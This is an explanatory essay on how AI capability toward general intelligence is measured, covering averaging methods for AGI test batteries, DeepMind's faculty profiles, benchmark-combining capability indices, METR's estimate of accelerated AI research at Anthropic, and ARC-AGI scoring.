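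In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Adding up ten abilities

When domain scores are combined with an arithmetic mean, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in a tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%, as it is for any system that scores 0% in at least one domain.

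Both are members of one family, the generalised mean. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, it is

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

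Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean can make a system look general when it fails completely at something essential. People's abilities depend on each other, he argues, and the weakest component often limits a complex machine. Rather than choose a single value of *p*, he averages *M*ₚ over all values from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*.

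He applied this method to the published domain scores, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, although the paper's current version gives 57%. The last row of the table shows his method's result for the imaginary system with one missing ability.

| System | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
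| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 81% | 25% | 0% | 38% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0%, not 16%. Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of 0.000001 so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. The tenth root of that floor is about 0.25, which is why the imaginary system gets 25%. With a floor of 0.001, it would get 50%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to the floor, and GPT-5 would still score about 22% with a true zero.

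A more serious problem is how strongly the coherence score depends on the weakest domain. If GPT-5 had been able to repeat a phone number in a new session, it might have earned one of the ten points for memory storage. That point would have raised its arithmetic mean only from 58% to 59% but doubled its coherence score, from 24% to about 49%, even though remembering a phone number surely doesn't bring a model twice as close to human-level ability.

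The geometric mean also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. One could reasonably treat memory storage and retrieval as a single ability. If those two domains are merged and the other scores stay the same, GPT-5 no longer has a zero, and its geometric mean is about 55%. Fourati shows that splitting a domain can lower the score. When he takes the geometric mean of the skills within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that domain drops from 70% to 19% with the paper's weights, or to 5% with equal weights, because GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to rule changes.

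As evidence from other tests, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on that test. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This evidence is weak because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and an easier set of puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

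Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with much of the criticism. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system with a 90% total and no memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'". Their remedy is to publish the ten domain scores alongside the total, which seems the better answer. People with severe amnesia can often still reason and hold a conversation, so it would be odd to score their general intelligence at zero. How much a missing ability matters depends on the task, so no single value of *p* can be right for every task.

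### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, sets out a framework of ten cognitive faculties and gives no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing a tempting but wrong response). The two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the basic ones.

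DeepMind's framework differs from *A Definition of AGI* in ways that affect what a system gets credit for. It has no separate domain for mathematics. It recommends measuring speed across all the faculties rather than as a separate faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. It includes control of a robot body under generation, whereas *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out physical skills. It also treats memory as one faculty, on the grounds that the division between short-term and long-term memory is a feature of human brains and may not apply to machines.

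DeepMind's protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that they cannot have been in the training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and present the ten percentages as a profile.

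A percentile has a clearer meaning than a count of thresholds. A result at the 30th percentile for attention means the system did better than 30% of the people tested. Testers still have to combine scores from several tasks into one for each faculty, so the problem of averaging remains within each faculty. DeepMind suggests that an item response model, which places test-takers and test items on one scale of ability and difficulty, might do this better than a simple average.

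The framework describes a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the half it outscores at reasoning is not the same half it outscores at social cognition. Few people would be above the median on all ten. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would be, and if the faculties were unrelated, about one in a thousand. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a more even profile than most adults.

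The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. DeepMind found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and noted that many good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on their questions. To help fill the gaps, it ran a competition called *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The competition had one track for each of those four faculties and a fifth for executive functions. The $200,000 in prizes included $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

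*Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, reports that one of those four prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test by its employees Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V. They tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, measuring how accurately each model judged its own confidence and then whether it declined to answer when it was unsure. A model can report that it is uncertain and still answer, which a test of accuracy alone would not reveal. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), another entrant describes building a benchmark for executive functions.

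DeepMind's announcement asked entrants to design evaluations and invited them to test them on leading models. This work contributes to the first stage of the protocol. A percentile profile also requires a large human sample, because in a group of a hundred the 99th percentile depends on one or two people.

In November 2026 DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that measures whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* raises a related difficulty for any profile, because a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task.

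### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate, and AI systems' scores need not follow the same pattern. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on other cognitive tests, which is why psychologists can learn a lot from a short test. A developer can train a model on matrix puzzles for hundreds of hours without improving its other abilities. AI systems' scores on different tests do tend to rise together as developers use more computing power in training, but they need not group into the same broad abilities as people's scores do.

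Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that the human correlations may not hold, but reply that the battery doesn't rely on them. They count Raven's matrices as a direct test of induction, worth four points, rather than as a sign of overall intelligence. They also give every domain the same weight, to reflect "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most in an AI system.

This is a good reply to the objection that the battery uses one test to predict the others, but a less convincing defence of the ten domains themselves. Psychologists drew the boundaries between domains by studying which scores correlate in people. Weighting the ten domains equally also still gives memory twice the weight of reasoning, because memory storage and memory retrieval are separate domains. Someone who takes no position on machine abilities could just as well have merged the two.

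The other half of the objection is that a machine may pass a human test by a different route than people do, or fail it for a different reason. On Raven's matrices, for example, Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, and then did better than most people. They also describe an engineer's experiment in which enlarging ARC puzzles, without changing their logic, greatly reduced the models' performance. Most people see the pictures without difficulty, so their mistakes on such tests are mainly failures of reasoning, whereas a model's mistakes may come from poor vision. Testing the models only on the picture version of Raven's matrices would have underestimated their reasoning.

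To draw a complicated picture, a person has to imagine it and then usually needs tools to put it on paper, while a model can output an image directly. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges this difference but still awards up to three points for generating images and videos, as a stand-in for imagination. In other domains, it tries to prevent models from passing without using the ability being tested. For instance, it bans internet search during tests of factual recall, and many passes also depend on checks for memorisation, such as rephrasing the questions.

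DeepMind takes nearly the opposite position. Its framework assesses what a system can do, regardless of how, and recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools. A chatbot that automatically saved notes about its user and consulted them a week later could earn credit for memory. *A Definition of AGI* would make the same chatbot a borderline case, because it rules out external tools but suggests that an added memory module might count as a real solution. DeepMind admits that its own approach also has awkward results. A system that looks up historical dates online demonstrates its ability to search rather than its memory, so the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

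How a system reaches its answers matters most when its scores are used to predict performance on untested tasks. A person who remembers a story after two days will probably remember some of it after two months. A model that keeps the story in its context window may answer better than the person after two days, but remember none of it once the window is full. DeepMind's main safeguard is to test each faculty with several tasks in different formats, because a shortcut that works on one may fail on another.

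DeepMind also acknowledges that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI systems will have abilities with no human equivalent. It expects a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. These predictions are reasonable, but DeepMind says researchers have yet to establish how strongly a weak score on any faculty predicts failure at practical work.

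## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

A capability index is a single number for each model, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. It uses whatever tests researchers have already run, whereas a test battery starts from a list of abilities that a general system ought to have. Researchers use an index mainly to track progress over several years, because no single benchmark stays useful for that long.

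Scores from different benchmarks can't go on the same chart, because the percentages don't show how much harder one test is than another. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025 because that exam is harder, and this was the best result of any model when the exam came out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A chart of MMLU scores alone would flatten out at around 90% in late 2024, and a chart of Humanity's Last Exam alone would show most earlier models close to zero.

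### Linking old tests to new ones

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can put players and chess puzzles on the same scale. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula is

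expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

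Here is an invented example with four models and two tests. The old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 73% | Not taken | 1 |
| X | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Y | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Z | Not taken | 73% | 5 |

Models X and Y took both tests. On the old test they scored 88% and 95%, which are σ(2) and σ(3), so X is at 2 and Y is at 3. On the new test they scored 12% and 27%, which are σ(−2) and σ(−1), so the new test has a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1. Model Z scored 73% on the new test, which is σ(1), so Z is one unit above that difficulty, at 5. This puts Z four units above W, even though they have no test in common. The formula predicts the missing scores as about 5% for W on the new test and over 99% for Z on the old one.

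This only works if enough models take both tests. If only Y had taken both, a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2 would have fit its 27% score equally well, and those values would have put Z at 4 instead of 5.

A nearly saturated test is also a poor link. If Y had scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, its estimated capability would have been about 3.5 instead of 3, whereas going from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by only 0.08. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the same formula to explain a trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty measure models precisely, but only within a narrow range of capability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a larger range but give noisier results, unless there are a great many of them.

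Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a program to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these were too weakly linked to the rest. They suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them. Epoch AI reports that the current index uses 41 benchmarks and that its statistical method now estimates uncertainty.

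Item response models normally use the result on each question. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into halves and entering them separately would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### The Artificial Analysis average

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the simulated robot test, takes a simpler approach. It gives every model the same tests and publishes a weighted average of the scores as its Intelligence Index. If test *b* has weight *w*_b and the model scores *s*_b on it, the index is the sum of *w*_b × *s*_b over all the tests, with weights that add up to 1. Readers can see how much each test counts and recalculate the index with weights they prefer. A benchmark's influence on the ECI is much harder to see, because it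 depends on the fitted slopes and on which models took the benchmark.

However, an average needs a score for every model on every test. In the invented example, averaging only the available scores would give W 73%, X 50%, Y 61% and Z 73%, so the weakest model would tie with the strongest. An average also saturates when its tests do. The firm then has to bring in harder tests, and scores from the new version aren't comparable with scores from the old one.

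This happened within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch, when Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On 7 September, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) introduced a revision that put both models at 53. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, dprkay calls some of the earlier scores for new models such as Astra "clearly silly". The revision may well have improved the index, but it also shows that a five-point lead can depend entirely on the choice of tests and weights.

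### The trend since 2023

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI rescales these units for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper's table, the original version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the strongest setting of GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, so 0.55 units would be about 13 points. Epoch AI's own figure, from data up to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra scores 167 on this index.

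Ho and colleagues used a program to find the date when the rate of progress changed most, and it identified April 2024. The rate was 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 afterwards. This was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for reporting an acceleration. They also tried the procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The 2024 result alone is therefore not very strong evidence of an acceleration.

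Other measures also point to an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four metrics around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test on which a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, but adds that it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration came partly from faster progress on the kinds of task that developers were training for.

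The index has no natural zero and no maximum. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as a day at 23°C is not 15% hotter than one at 20°C.

The ECI also has no human reference point. People could take the same benchmarks and be given a capability score, but it would depend heavily on which benchmarks they took. Many adults can solve a simple visual puzzle that a strong model fails, but can't answer a graduate chemistry question that the model answers easily. The formula uses one order of difficulty for every test-taker, so it can't fit both results. Astra's score of 167 is therefore useful for comparing Astra with other models, but it doesn't show how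 far Astra is from human level.

Equal steps on the scale are not necessarily equal gains in usefulness. The formula only relates capability to test scores. On a test with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. Whether the trend is a straight line also depends on the choice of scale. If Ho and colleagues had published e^*C* instead of *C*, with the formula adjusted to match, they would have predicted exactly the same benchmark scores, but a steady gain of 0.55 units a year would have become growth of 73% a year, an ever-steeper curve. A claim that capability is growing "twice as fast" therefore also depends on the scale they chose.

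### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but they used one for simplicity and checked how well it predicted the scores they had. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40.

They also compared the index with METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of task a model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so combining benchmarks evidently helps. But newer models do better on both the index and the time horizon, and any two things that rise over the same years will correlate, so the 85% is less impressive than it looks.

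The prediction errors differ between model families. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which Greg Burnham found two main components in almost the same data: one that resembles the index, and another, which he named "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

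Such specialisation can change how models rank. In Ho and colleagues' table, o3-mini scores 2.29 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship in mid-2025, scores 2.26. They suspect their benchmarks are biased towards domains such as mathematics and reasoning. With more programming tests, Opus 4 would probably have ranked above o3-mini.

Several studies have looked for a common factor behind models' scores, using the factor analysis that psychologists apply to people's test scores. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) covers 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and reports a single factor that explains 85% of the variance. Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) covers 591 models and 12 tests. It also found a strong general factor, along with a narrower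 one for knowledge, reading and writing.

*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and colleagues, analyses 29 models on 27 tasks and concludes that their abilities are "not monolithic". Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results better than one. Maimon and colleagues' *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025), with 60 models and 44 tasks, also identifies a small set of distinct skills and criticises averaging all results into one score. These findings do not rule out a general factor, since Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes one with broad abilities below it.

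The harder question is what produces the common factor. If a school gives the same vocabulary and arithmetic tests to all its pupils, from age five to eighteen, the two sets of scores will correlate strongly with each other and with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Similarly, a sample of language models includes small models with little training and huge models with a great deal, and the well-trained ones do better at nearly everything. If two tests each correlated at 0.9 with the amount of training and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

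Ilić's data include a partial check on this. The general factor had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of parameters, a measure of model size, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the factor (0.49² ≈ 0.24). But size is a poor measure of training because it leaves out the amount and quality of the data. Many leaderboard models are also modified copies of the same few originals, so the 1,232 models amount to far fewer independent cases. A better test would compare models of similar size and date to see how much of the common factor remained.

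When tracking progress, it may not matter much why benchmark scores are correlated. One number will be a reasonable summary as long as developers keep improving their models at everything together. It becomes misleading when a developer improves some skills much faster than others. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A score can also overstate a model's general ability if its developer concentrates on the skills that the index includes.

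### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 a capability index became the main public evidence for a claim that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks examining how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay for the work.

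The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed from interviews and other internal evidence that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain.

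Staff reports would suggest a far bigger effect. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

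The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

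METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Near the top of a test, as with model Y's 95% and 97%, a small change in the score greatly changes the estimated capability. The newest models are therefore the hardest to place on the scale, and they have the most influence on the estimate of recent growth.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5, a public model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

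These models matter because Anthropic may have made one big jump, rather than a lasting increase in pace, when it introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus line. For example, a developer that normally gains 15 points a year might build a much larger model one spring, six points above its usual trend, and then carry on gaining 15 points a year. It would gain 21 points in the year of the jump, 1.4 times the usual amount, and a straight line through that year's models would look steeper. The following year it would gain 15 again. A developer whose pace had risen 1.9 times would gain 28.5 points in both years.

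The models that came after the first Mythos should show which explanation is right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi argues that the public models alone were consistent with a jump followed by the old rate of progress. But thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule that out, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend.

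A jump and a faster pace could both be real. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the points fitted quite well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times faster than before. The figure was 1.69 if the faster pace began ten weeks after the first Mythos model. dprkay concludes that the pace has now roughly doubled, but that for much of 2026 the acceleration was more like 1.5 times. This view differs less from METR's than the phrase "a single jump" suggests. It is also one person's fit to a handful of points with large error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise.

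The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster simply because the company adopted large-scale training for reasoning, as OpenAI had done earlier. The argument, in a thread that began in 2024 under the title *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, uses only Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and because they were then the best available, the frontier sped up as well. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier did not double its pace twice and reach four times its original rate.

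This would explain why METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers, since OpenAI's faster progress would raise the rate before October 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its claim that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration is about October 2026. A chart of index scores can't show what caused the acceleration, because better AI assistants for researchers and a better training method can produce the same slope.

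METR had other evidence about the cause, but its agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In one passage quoted by dprkay, an Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the data appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

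Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but outsiders have only a chart and METR's word to rely on. thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR is more cautious. It writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about them.

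METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because AECI mostly tests work that is easy to check. If Anthropic's models have improved less at vaguer work, the index overstates their overall progress. It would also overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks it may have been. But the index could instead understate progress, since METR also found signs that it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

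## Tests of learning on unfamiliar problems

The ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) are François Chollet's attempt to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how he defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). By the end of 2026, AI systems had scored above 85% on all three versions.

### Skill that developers can buy

Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. They would score the same on a test of playing strength, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. A third program might play just as well with no practice because a programmer had written a winning strategy into it, in which case the intelligence would be mostly the programmer's.

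Chollet's definition takes account of both shortcuts. Priors are what a system already knows when it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met. For a given level of skill at one task, a simplified version of his formula is

learning efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

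Suppose two learners start with 10 units of relevant knowledge each, and one needs 10 units of experience to reach the required skill while the other needs 190. If the test were equally unfamiliar to both, the first would be ten times as efficient, because it used 20 units in total and the other used 200. The real gap would be wider, because the test is more familiar to a learner who has practised more. The full definition averages such results over a range of tasks. Chollet argues that general AI should be measured over a human range of tasks, and that the system should start with knowledge similar to a person's.

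He measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate for a real AI system. The ARC tests are a practical substitute. They use only "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals, and they give the test-taker very little to learn from.

### From puzzles to games

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 cells by 30, and a final grid whose partner is missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the final grid. In one public task, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, and in the second grid the black cells completely enclosed by green have turned yellow. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC-AGI-2, released in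 March 2025, has the same format but often requires several rules in sequence, and people need about five minutes for an average task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, which its designers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The game tu93, for example, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that, so she has to find out which shape she controls, what the other shapes do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

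Early models often failed even after working out part of a game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they would notice, for instance, that a key rotated an object, but form a false idea of how the whole game worked.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, explains how the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked whether games were too similar to each other by comparing the programs that solve them. Two games were too similar if solving them separately took a total of 400 lines of code but a single 200-line program could solve both.

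### The human reference and the score

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. In an online discussion of the test, François Chollet pointed out that many of the participants were unemployed or under-employed, and that other benchmarks often use people with PhDs.

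About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. This is why it says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, bp35.

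The score depends on actions as well as success. If the human reference for a level is *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The 1% score is mostly theoretical because, according to ARC Prize's paper, official tests stop the AI at five times the number of actions people need, where it would score 4%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions penalises blind search. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries tried large numbers of actions to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

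The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the first level is an easy introduction. Levels the AI fails to complete count as zero. For a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, which gives results like these:

| Performance | Game score |
|---|---|
| All six levels in the human number of actions | 100% |
| First five levels in the human number, sixth not completed | 71% |
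| First three levels in the human number, the rest not completed | 29% |
| All six levels in twice the human number | 25% |

The penalty is so severe that a system that finishes the whole game at half the human efficiency scores less than one that gets stuck halfway, as the last two rows show.

At launch, the human reference was the second-best player's number of actions, and the maximum level score was 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that both rules changed on 14 April. The reference is now the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. ARC Prize made this change because luck could decide who came second on a level. It raised the maximum to 1.15 because a player who easily beat the reference on every level but one still could not reach 100%. Together, the changes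 raised scores by about half a percentage point.

A game score still can't exceed 100%, but the extra credit can make up for a weak level. In the six-level game, an AI that used 10% fewer actions than the reference on the first five levels could use 26% more on the sixth and still score 100%. ARC Prize's claim that 100% means matching the median on *every* level is therefore slightly too strong under its new rules.

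The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses records of play to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% would therefore be well below the official human reference but above this estimated average.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The complaint is fair as far as the 100% goes, because the selection rule guarantees it. It doesn't explain the low AI scores, though. ARC Prize selected games that people could solve and that random play could not, whereas the makers of Humanity's Last Exam removed questions that existing models got right. momom2 also thinks the score is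 close to a binary measure of whether a system matches the best humans. Scores since then have included 17.5%, 38.6% and 62.7%, so it does separate systems below human level.

### How quickly each version fell

Chollet's first test held out for about five years. The second took less than two, and the third about six months.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | About 20% |
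| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

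The competition entries and the commercial models worked under different conditions. The winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, announced on 4 December 2026, used open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, which nobody had won the year before. The ARC-AGI-2 winner also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, 1.40 percentage points behind first place.

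The average person scores far below 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and on its successor. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% as better than the human average, and discusses why only two to five people out of nine found the intended solution.

The foundation believes that success on the first two versions came partly from training on similar puzzles. Memorising puzzles would not have been enough, because official scoring used private ones. But a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, little in the private set could be unfamiliar to the model.

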